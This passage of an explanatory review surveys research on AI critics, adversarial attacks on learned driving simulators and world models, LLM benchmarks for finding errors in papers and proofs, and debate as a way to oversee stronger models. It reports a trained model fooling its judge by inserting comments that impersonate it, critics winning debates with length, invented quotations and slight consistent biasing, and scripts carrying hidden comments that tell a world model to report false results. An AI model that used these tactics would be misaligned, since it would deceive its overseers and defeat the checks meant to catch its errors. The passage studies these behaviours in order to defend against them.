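The percentages are also hard to compare between studies. *CCFM* (2026) reports collision rates of 46.4 and 83.1 per cent on the same two collections of recordings, but with a different planner driving the car and some loss of realism. A higher figure could come from a better critic, a weaker planner or less realistic traffic.

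A method that only changes the behaviour of recorded vehicles also can't add a missing one, such as the van behind the braking car. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) inserts new vehicles into scenes that Waymo recorded, constructing the moment of collision first and then generating the movements around it. It finds that methods limited to existing vehicles can turn only a small share of the recordings into collisions. Inserting vehicles lets the critic search a wider range of scenarios, but somebody still has to decide what kinds of object it may insert.

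### Attacking a learned simulator

Some newer simulators are neural networks that generate video of a drive, usually from a road map and the positions of nearby objects. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that a physics simulator may come with stated conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises. They also warn that realistic images can hide physical errors. If the driving system and the simulator learned from the same recordings, they may miss the same hazards.

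In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked two simulators of this kind by making small changes to their internal representations of the map and the objects. In a targeted attack, they tried to produce a particular false scene, such as one with an added vehicle or a changed traffic light. The attack needs full access to the simulator's parameters, which a developer's own critic would normally have.

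Twenty volunteers with driving experience rated the generated videos for missing or unrecognisable objects, impossible movements and unsafe reactions to danger. They judged 55 per cent of the targeted attacks successful on the newer simulator, DriveDreamer2, and 41 per cent on the older one, DriveDreamer. Guo and colleagues give no corresponding figure for unaltered videos, so it isn't clear how many of these faults the simulators would have produced without the attacks.

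The researchers also had GPT-5, a language model from 2025, rate the videos by the same criteria. It judged only 30 per cent of the attacks on DriveDreamer2 successful. In one video that human raters flagged and GPT-5 passed, each frame looked normal but an oncoming bus turned into a truck. An AI judge that checks whether frames look realistic could easily miss this kind of error.

The effect on driving was small. With the altered videos, a planner's collision rate rose from 0.15 to 0.19 per cent, and an object detector trained on them scored about 4 per cent lower than one trained on unaltered videos. The attack shows that small changes to the inputs can produce false scenes, but it does not measure how often a simulator makes such errors without an attack.

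### Keeping the adversary close to normal behaviour

A critic can also look for errors in a learned simulator by acting in the real environment and comparing what happens with what the simulator predicted. Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, did this with the video game Minecraft, where reality is cheap to consult. Their world model predicts the next moments of video from the player's actions. The procedure has four steps:

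1. Train the world model on recordings of human players.
2. Let an AI agent play the real game, and reward it for reaching situations that the world model predicts badly.
3. Store the worst predictions, giving priority to errors that the world model hasn't yet learned to avoid.
4. Train the world model on a mixture of these cases and the original recordings, then return to step 2.

The adversary also receives a penalty for departing from normal play, proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its action probabilities differ from those of a reference agent that learned from people. Suppose the reference agent swings the camera sharply in 10 per cent of moments. If the adversary does so in 20 per cent of moments, the divergence is about 0.04. If it does so in 90 per cent, the divergence is about 1.76, so the penalty is about 40 times as large.

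Without enough of this pressure, the adversary finds a shortcut. When Güzel and colleagues used a weak penalty, the agent thrashed the camera around. The world model predicted the resulting blur badly, so the agent earned high rewards, but what it found didn't help the model learn. The better-constrained agents found 27 combinations of actions that were in neither the human recordings nor the comparison data, none of which this agent found.

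PROWL's world model also received extra training, which might have improved it even without an adversary. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained another copy for the same time and with the same procedure, but with new data from the reference agent. They tested all the models on 300 clips from three tasks not used in training. Lower numbers are better.

| World model | Overall error | Motion error | Motion error on the hardest tenth |
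|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 0.651 | 28.2 | 37.1 |
| Extra training without an adversary | 0.645 | 25.6 | 31.6 |
| Extra training with an adversary | 0.629 | 24.6 | 29.4 |

Training with the adversary reduced the overall error by about 2.5 per cent compared with the same amount of ordinary training, and the motion error by 4 per cent, or 7 per cent on the hardest clips. The extra training alone accounted for about 70 per cent of the total improvement in motion error, but most of the improvement in overall error came from the adversary. The benefit was larger on the kinds of cases the adversaries had looked for. On failures found by other adversaries, the motion error was up to 8.9 per cent lower than with ordinary training.

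These modest gains come from one run per configuration in a single game. Güzel and colleagues also used one configuration for the tests in the table and another for the failures found by other adversaries, so no single version of the world model produced all the best results. Still, the comparison suggests that an adversary can find useful errors that ordinary play misses.

In a safety audit, though, an adversary kept close to normal behaviour can miss real errors. Camera-thrashing revealed one in the world model, even if it was useless for training. A planner that uses the model may also behave unlike a person because, as Wang and colleagues note, optimisation can favour actions whose results a model predicts too optimistically. "Normal" should therefore mean normal for the system that will use the model, and that system may change after the audit. It would make sense to run one adversary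 with a strong penalty for departing from normal behaviour, to find the likely errors, and another with a weak penalty, to find errors that a planner might exploit.

### Software agents that check actions in a simulation

The same problem arises for AI agents that work with computers. Before running a command, such an agent can use a text-based world model to predict the result. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-up script that should delete old files from a project folder. The agent checks the script with the world model first, but its prediction assumes that a setting contains the folder's location. On the real machine the setting is empty, so the script deletes system files instead.

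To measure how often predictions fail, the researchers had a language model write 700 short scripts in seven categories, each aimed at a different weakness. They ran the scripts in an isolated environment and compared the results with the predictions of two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exact output for 48 per cent of the scripts and Meta's model for 23 per cent. Both did much better at predicting the exit code, which indicates whether a script finished normally. Qwen-AgentWorld got it right for 91 per cent of the scripts and Meta's model for 77 per cent.

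Those averages don't show that both models are biased towards predicting success, which makes them least reliable as safety checks when a script is going to fail. For scripts that finished normally, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the right exit code 97 per cent of the time. For the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, its accuracy fell to 49 per cent and that of Meta's model to 1 per cent. In a separate test, both models underestimated running times in 95 per cent of cases.

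Qwen-AgentWorld wrongly predicted the output of 95 per cent of the scripts that depended on outside conditions, such as the state of a network connection. That figure exaggerates the danger because the researchers required an exact match, so getting the time of day wrong counts as much as failing to predict that files will disappear. They also measured wrong predictions, not damage done by working agents. But an attacker needs only one harmful script that the world model wrongly approves.

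Hidden instructions worked less well than the researchers had expected. Some scripts contained comments with instructions for the world model to ignore the code and report a false result. Qwen-AgentWorld still predicted the correct output for 96 per cent of these scripts, and Meta's model did so for 55 per cent. Training a model to simulate programs may teach it to ignore comments, since they don't affect what a program does.

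Imgrund and colleagues regard several of the weaknesses as fundamental. No program can compute how long every other program will run, and no model can determine the state of a machine it hasn't inspected. The world models in this study gave a single prediction, but a sound over-approximation, which covers every possible outcome, could still be safe to use. For the clean-up script, it would include both a correct setting and an empty one, so the agent would have to check the setting before deleting anything. For a long calculation, it would include the program never finishing, so the agent would set a time limit.

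## How good are language models at finding real flaws?

Running a script shows whether a prediction about it was right. Measuring how well a critic finds flaws is harder, because someone has to know which flaws the work contains. Researchers therefore collect mistakes that authors have admitted, or plant errors in sound work, and then count how many the critic catches.

### Missed flaws and invented flaws

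Recall is the share of existing flaws that a critic finds, and precision is the share of its objections that are correct. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published AI research, and measured its recall and precision.

| Measure | Out of | Correct or found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: objections to published papers | 316 | 263 | 83.2% |
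| Recall: errors planted in other papers | 90 | 54 | 60% |

The rows come from different papers. To measure recall, the researchers had to plant errors, because nobody knows how many a published paper already contains. They ran the checker three times on each altered paper and averaged the results to get the 54. To measure precision, they checked its objections to 60 papers in which it had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake. Its precision may be lower on better papers.

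Recall and precision each mean little alone, because a critic can get perfect recall by objecting to every line and may get perfect precision by raising a single safe objection.

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. Suppose somebody changes the car's braking value from 7 to 9 m/s² in one line of the model. The stated stopping distance of 21 metres no longer follows, and a critic can catch the error by redoing the calculation. But an author who wrongly believes that wet roads allow 7 m/s² will use that value throughout, so the document will contain no contradiction. Language models also write many of the planted errors, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) warns that these errors may tend to be the kinds that language models notice.

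*sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a manuscript checker that found 67 of 68 planted errors. When a language model reviewed the checker's top findings on real papers, it confirmed only 14 per cent and rejected 60 per cent. The planted errors tested the easiest part of the checker's job, because they were broken citations and cross-references, which simple text checks can catch. Most of the false alarms on real papers came instead from searching databases for the papers' references.

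Planted errors can also make a critic look worse than it is. When Nguyen's group examined 40 of its planted errors by hand, two turned out not to be errors and five were ambiguous, so even a perfect critic could lose marks on those seven.

### Early critics of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries, including the models' own. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Larger models were better critics, but their own summaries were harder to criticise. They also compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could say what was wrong, and the results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. That knowledge wouldn't help in a contest over a world model, because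 the judge needs an objection that someone can check.

CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, caught many real bugs in code that language models had written, but it also invented some. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer invented ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) still say that such critics are imperfect aids to supervision because they invent problems.

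### Errors in scientific papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a test built from 83 recent papers in ten fields. The papers contain 91 errors that their own authors had acknowledged and that were serious enough for a correction or a retraction. The best of ten language models, OpenAI's o3, reached 21.1 per cent recall and 6.1 per cent precision.

The researchers calculated that precision figure strictly, counting every objection that didn't match a known error as false. They argue from case studies that the papers are unlikely to contain further errors. But Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers, so some of o3's "false" objections may well have been right.

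Newer models do much better on at least part of this material. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) used the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers as a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2 per cent) in a single pass, while Google's tool, PAT, found 26 (89.7 per cent) with the same model. PAT divides a paper into segments, spends more computing time on the difficult ones and then merges the reports, using web search to catch invented references.

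These scores aren't comparable with o3's 21.1 per cent. The subset leaves out duplicated images, on which o3 had scored zero, and the grader accepted any description that was logically equivalent to the known error. The retractions are also public, so a newer model may have been trained on them. Jayaram and colleagues don't report precision for this test.

Scores on planted errors have risen too, though the tests differ. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could rank the most suspicious passages in 713 papers, each altered to include an error that undermined one of its main claims. GPT-5's top ten included the planted error 39.1 per cent of the time. In June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported that a review system using GPT-5.5 found 71.6 per cent of the errors planted in 24 papers from eight fields, compared with 59.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 with a single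 prompt. The system reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, which helps it detect when a later passage conflicts with an earlier one.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 again did best, finding 71. The two independent tests agree closely, which makes the figure of about 70 per cent more believable, but neither measured precision. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct.

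### Steps in mathematical proofs

A proof is closer to a formal model than a psychology paper is, because each step either follows or doesn't. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three language models wrote for competition problems. They judged 780 of the steps wrong.

The researchers scored critics by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct steps a critic accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects. A critic that approves everything scores 50 per cent. GPT-5 scored 86.5 per cent and the older GPT-4.1 only 56.2. Weak critics failed mostly by marking almost every step as correct.

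In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the small model GPT-5.4 mini on the same set. They combined up to eight runs by rejecting any step that at least one run had rejected, which caught about 90 per cent of the wrong steps. Combined this way, extra runs tend to raise recall and lower precision, because each run can only add rejections.

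The researchers also tried rewriting each proof as self-contained pieces, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checking them separately. On the competition problems, this found about as many errors as the ordinary method, with fewer false alarms. It found clearly more errors than the ordinary method in a new collection of 100 mathematics papers with 109 naturally occurring errors, which the papers' authors had later corrected. Checking the parts of a large world model separately might also help, though it could miss errors that arise only when the parts interact.

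The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models judge whole proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 per cent for a small open model to 87.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's score by 27 points because it led the model to reject correct proofs.

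In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a plain language model identified the errors in eight of ten invalid research-level proofs. It missed the errors in the other two, which presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking form, in an area the model didn't know well. Ten proofs are too few for a reliable rate, but a language model could miss a false assumption in a specialised world model in the same way.

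### Counterexamples and software bugs

Finding a counterexample is harder for a critic than giving a verdict, because the critic has to construct a case that fails. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel et al., 2025) tested whether models can do this with REFUTE, a set of 324 wrong programs from programming contests. The critic received the problem and the program and had to produce a valid input on which the program gave the wrong answer. Another program then compared the output with that of a correct solution, so no judge had to assess an argument.

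On REFUTE, the best models of early 2025 succeeded on fewer than 9 per cent of the programs. One of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, could have solved nearly half of the problems itself, judging by its contest rating. Showing it a correct solution raised its score only to 9.3 per cent. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by removing programs that random inputs could break and favouring those that had passed many tests. The published scores predate GPT-5 and later models, so they are not a guide to how well current models would do.

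Pandit and colleagues' result looks like the opposite, since their models were usually better at checking the steps of a solution than at writing correct ones. The results probably differ because a critic can mark a step as wrong without showing a case in which it fails, much as the critics of 2022 could recognise a bad summary without naming the fault. A contest over a world model requires the harder skill of finding a failing case whenever an objection depends on one.

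More attempts help if a program can check them. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) reports results on 1,058 formal problems from textbooks of mathematical counterexamples. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, solved 19 on the first attempt and 103 within nine. *CodeHacker* (2026) also gives its critic several attempts to find flaws in programs that passed a benchmark's tests but fail the official contest tests. Such programs are good practice material because a world model will also have passed some checks before the critics see it.

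Contest programs are short and come with a full statement of what they should do. Real software is often long and lacks such a statement, and its total number of bugs is unknown. The attack on the verified zlib program shows that a search for flaws in real software can succeed, but one success is not enough to estimate recall or a false-alarm rate.

### Invented and trivial objections

A language model can raise many false alarms for each real flaw it finds. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten objections per run and has a 10 per cent chance in each run of finding a critical error. Ten runs produce about 100 objections and, on average, find the error once. If the runs are independent, there is still a 35 per cent chance that none of them finds it.

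Users of these tools report the same problem. Google offered an earlier version of PAT to authors at two computer science conferences, and over 90 per cent of those who answered a survey found its feedback mostly or very helpful. But only 56 per cent at one conference and 65 per cent at the other said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Authors can tolerate inaccurate feedback because they know their own work and can dismiss a bad comment quickly. A judge who understands the model less well than the critic does would find bad comments harder to dismiss.

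Nguyen and colleagues put their review system online with Claude Opus 4.6, and users gave its comments 407 positive votes and 283 negative ones. A language model then sorted the negative votes by likely reason, attributing 38.5 per cent to false alarms, 22.3 per cent to authors dismissing correct comments, 17.3 per cent to trivial points and 15.2 per cent to unreasonable demands for detail. Users voted on only 2.5 per cent of the comments, so the votes are a poor estimate of overall precision.

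Even correct objections are often minor. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 263 of the checker's 316 objections but considered only 86 potentially serious, or about 27 per cent of all the objections. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar tendency when they compared AI reviews with human ones. People wrote 39 per cent of all the comments but 80 per cent of those about a paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty.

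Language models can see more than surface faults. In the planted-error test, the best system found 85 per cent of the flaws in experimental design but only 47 per cent of the small changes to formulas. Critics may notice serious flaws but report them among many small ones. The rule that an objection must affect the outcome would at least exclude unimportant typos.

### Critics that approve too much

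Naik and colleagues describe two common ways a language model accepts a bad proof. It may repeat the flawed reasoning and agree with it, or supply the missing argument itself and fail to report the gap. A critic could make the second mistake with a world model by assuming, without saying so, that the author had allowed for wet roads somewhere else.

One of the researchers' prompts makes use of this gap-filling by asking the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. They collected 12 prompts of different kinds. An open model found 137 of 140 errors when its results across these prompts were combined, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. The combined result probably overstates how well the prompts would work on new proofs, because the researchers had tuned them on the same proofs. The prompts also caused up to 37.3 per cent of correct proofs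 to be rejected.

A critic might also defer to an author who sounds confident. The proof tests are consistent with this, since critics accepted false claims presented in a rigorous form. But the tests didn't vary the author's tone, so they can't distinguish deference from simply missing the error.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are more lenient towards their own work. When Pandit and colleagues had three models check their own and one another's proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in either of the others'. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's proofs, so those errors may just have been harder to find. Gemini accepted 93 per cent of the correct steps in its own proofs and 85 per cent of those in GPT-5's, which suggests that it followed its own style of reasoning more easily. Using a critic from another developer is a sensible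 precaution, though the size of the benefit is unclear.

### Do different critics miss the same flaws?

Several critics are useful only to the extent that they fail on different things. The most precise measurement concerns judges rather than critics. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of ten AI judges, and concluded that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for n judges with an average correlation of ρ gives the same answer:

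$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

With this correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

Choosing better models doesn't stop them from sharing errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they come from the same developer, and also if they are individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge.

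One correct objection is enough to expose a flaw, so a group of critics misses a flaw only when every critic does. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models from different developers together found 83.3 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 71.6 per cent for GPT-5.5 alone, so critics from different developers do find different flaws. But all six missed 16.7 per cent of the errors, far more than the 0.7 per cent that multiplying their miss rates would predict if their misses were independent.

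Some of that gap may reflect the few planted "errors" that weren't really errors, and some errors are harder than others for any reader to find. For safety, the size of the gap matters more than its cause, because anyone who multiplied the miss rates of these six critics would have underestimated the share of undetected errors by a factor of more than 20.

Pooling the systems' findings gave Litvak better results. The general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 errors, and adding two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times revealed no new errors, so money for extra runs would have been better spent on a different model. Pooling also means more comments to read. The eleven systems that Litvak ranked made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, presumably with many duplicates.

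People may add more variety to the criticisms than another language model would. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on average, human reviewers and AI systems agreed on only 23 per cent of the paragraphs that either had criticised. Disagreement alone doesn't show that both sides were right, but human reviewers also raised about nine concerns per paper with the work as a whole that no AI system mentioned.

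### From papers and proofs to world models

None of these tests had a critic examine a world model. The results probably apply best to flaws like those tested, such as a wrong derivation or two conflicting rules. They may also apply to some false assumptions. For example, Bianchi and colleagues' checker noticed that one paper described a dataset as having 30 million entries when it has about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have known the figure from training. A critic could also know from training that a deceleration of 7 m/s² is too high for a wet road, but not what a new car's brakes can do.

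Language models have more trouble finding missing variables. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that the researchers might have left out unfavourable results. Litvak notes that language models are bad at identifying deleted text even when they have the original document for comparison.

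Omissions from a world model are probably even harder to find. Psychologists have conventions about what a paper should disclose, so a critic could work through a checklist. Litvak also knew which sentences were missing, whereas nobody has a complete list of causal pathways or hazards to score a critic against.

Researchers could still build a partial test from the 107 game models that failed to match their references in the study by Djaffal and colleagues. These models contain natural errors by AI authors, and the references provide an answer key. A critic would see the written description and the faulty model but not the reference. People would first have to remove the harmless differences between the models and their references, or the test would reward critics for reporting them.

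Accident investigations could provide known flaws for testing critics on real systems. Critics would receive a world model from before an accident and have to name the factor that investigators later identified. The accident would need to be more recent than the critics' training data so that they couldn't remember the cause. Even then, the test would measure only how often critics find omissions that have already led to an accident.

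## Do judges decide better after hearing AI critics?

During a contest, the judge has to decide whether a critic has named the right factor before any accident report can confirm it, and usually knows less than the critic does. If a critic finds 70 per cent of the flaws in a world model and the judge upholds 80 per cent of its correct objections, only 56 per cent of the flaws lead to a repair. If the judge also upholds false alarms, the author will change parts that were sound.

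Researchers have tested whether weaker judges, both human and AI, decide better after reading arguments from stronger AI systems. The experiments use factual questions, programming problems and mathematics rather than world models, but the judges face a similar difficulty.

### Comparing debate with a single adviser

In a typical experiment, the researchers know the answer to a question but the judge doesn't. Two copies of a strong language model argue for opposite answers over a few rounds, and the judge picks one. Researchers usually compare this setup with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. In many studies, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser is correct only half the time.

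This makes consultancy easy to beat. Elasky and colleagues therefore let the adviser argue for its own answer. A debate can also beat consultancy and still leave the judge making worse decisions than with no advice.

Researchers also have to control for what judges already know, because judges who are right 85 per cent of the time after a debate may have been right just as often before it. One solution is to put the same questions to judges without a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. They also arranged for about half the judges to start with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, so they could count how many judges the debate corrected and how many it misled.

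Early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2023, Michael and others hid a text from human judges but let the debaters quote it, and debate beat consultancy. In 2024, Khan and others found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker AI judges when the text was hidden. Kenton and others tested tasks without hidden text that year, and debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of the early gains came from passing on evidence rather than from better checking. The hidden-text results are therefore more relevant to a critic who brings traffic counts the judge hasn't seen than to one who disputes a formula the judge can see.

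### People as judges

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers also had AI judges assess the debates. The table shows some results for judges working alone, and its AI judges received no instructions about what to believe.

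| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.38% | 76.56% | 0.041 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

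A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the format made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, debate helped people. Consultancy didn't, but it did make them more confident, which is worse than having no effect.

The gain among human judges is encouraging but less solid than it looks. The debate group started below 50 per cent, so its members could have gained almost nine of their 16 points by guessing at random. The consultancy group started at about 50 per cent and could not have gained in this way. The percentages imply about 92 judges, which gives a margin of error of about ten points on the final 57.6 per cent. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts verify them.

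Judges who were more confident were more often right. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3 per cent of judges were correct after the debate, compared with 74 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A contest could therefore send low-confidence verdicts for a second opinion.

Groups of judges who voted were more accurate than single judges. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, and giving confident judges more weight raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Having several people read the objection and vote separately therefore seems to be a better use of their time than having them discuss it.

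### When AI judges benefit

The AI judges in the table had less to gain because most already knew the answers. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 did significantly worse after consultancy, and its decline after debate was not quite significant.

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges true or false beliefs through their instructions. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from about 50 to 60 per cent. But it made Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to keep its assigned belief. When that belief was false, the model's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after debate. The researchers suggest that debate is better at supplying missing information than at overturning a belief. The instructions may also have confused the judges by telling them both to answer from an assigned perspective and to abandon it for a good enough argument.

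Elasky and colleagues explain more clearly when a critic helps. Their judge sees a problem and a stronger model's answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. Before the judge decides, the same stronger model acts as a critic and states whether it agrees with the answer and why. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which stays low if a judge approves everything. For each of the two verdicts, F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 averages the two scores. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70 per cent but its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

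| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
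| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairs, the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check, while in the other two it tended to summarise what the critic had written. The critics in those two pairs were also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge had little to learn from them. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few for a general rule. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points.

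Where debate worked, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct answers barely changed. This is the right kind of improvement for a safety audit, because the dangerous error is wrongly approving a model.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict with and without later rebuttals in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. On the programming problems, adding a second adviser to consultancy didn't close the gap, so the gain didn't come simply from more computing time. A single independent critique may therefore be enough for this kind of task, as long as someone first tests whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what it reads.

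Adding more AI judges is a poor substitute for that test. Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach agreement through discussion. This lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent, because judges in the minority switched sides about ten times as often as those in the majority. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. Those judges also had different personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models alone.

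### Critics that exploit the judge

In the experiments so far, nobody trained the critics against the judge. Such training creates a new danger, because a critic rewarded for winning can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of finding the author's mistakes.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this with competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using the verdicts of a weaker judge, Flash Lite, as its reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the model's answers contained such comments. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and its checking became superficial, while the model's rewards kept rising even as its answers got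 worse.

The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when trained on the true answers. The judge's longer reliability matters more than the two-point gain, because in a field without known correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

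The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing more, since the judge favoured long answers. Limiting each critique to at most 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They report that a parallel study by Wells and others also found critics winning with spurious objections, even as the answers improved.

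This got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and keeping its responses under 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the answer and claimed that the author had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the author reply made the weaker judge more reliable and improved the answers. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, as in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. A contest over a world model should therefore let the author reply, especially if the critics were trained to win and the judge is weak.

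Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. One version of the instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but after training it nitpicked as much as a critic without that instruction. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was correct or not, and it learned only slowly. The same model learned to recognise correct solutions accurately when it acted as the judge, so its trouble as a critic was in persuading the judge.

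### Misleading with true statements

A critic can also influence a judge without making a false claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can use accurate evidence that also points to neglected maintenance. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but may also form a view about who is to blame, which the debate was not about.

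Their paper is mathematical and includes no experiment with judges. In their model, the debater reports a probability in each round. If the opponent disputes a report, the judge tests it and rejects it only if the error exceeds a fixed tolerance. A debater can shift every report slightly in the same direction, stay within the tolerance and win about as often as before. Each shift reveals very little, but the shifts add up to a clear signal over many rounds.

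The proposed defence is to check the average error over many rounds. Random errors partly cancel out, so averaging over 100 rounds can expose a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one a single-round check could detect. This requires more work from the judge and counters only this particular strategy.

Similarly, a critic auditing the car might file ten correct objections about the brakes and none about the camera. The judge would be right to uphold all ten, but the author would then spend the available time on the brakes. The record of a contest should therefore list the parts of the model that no critic has challenged.

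### As the gap in ability grows

People would most like help with AI systems much more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well oversight works as this gap grows, using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has a rating of G and its opponent a rating of H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

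$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}.$$

Players with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, while a player rated 400 points below an opponent has about a 9 per cent chance. A model's general rating may not match its skill at oversight, so the researchers measured the two separately. They had language models play four games and fitted lines relating skill in each game to general ability. They then calculated the best result from a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every step has to succeed.

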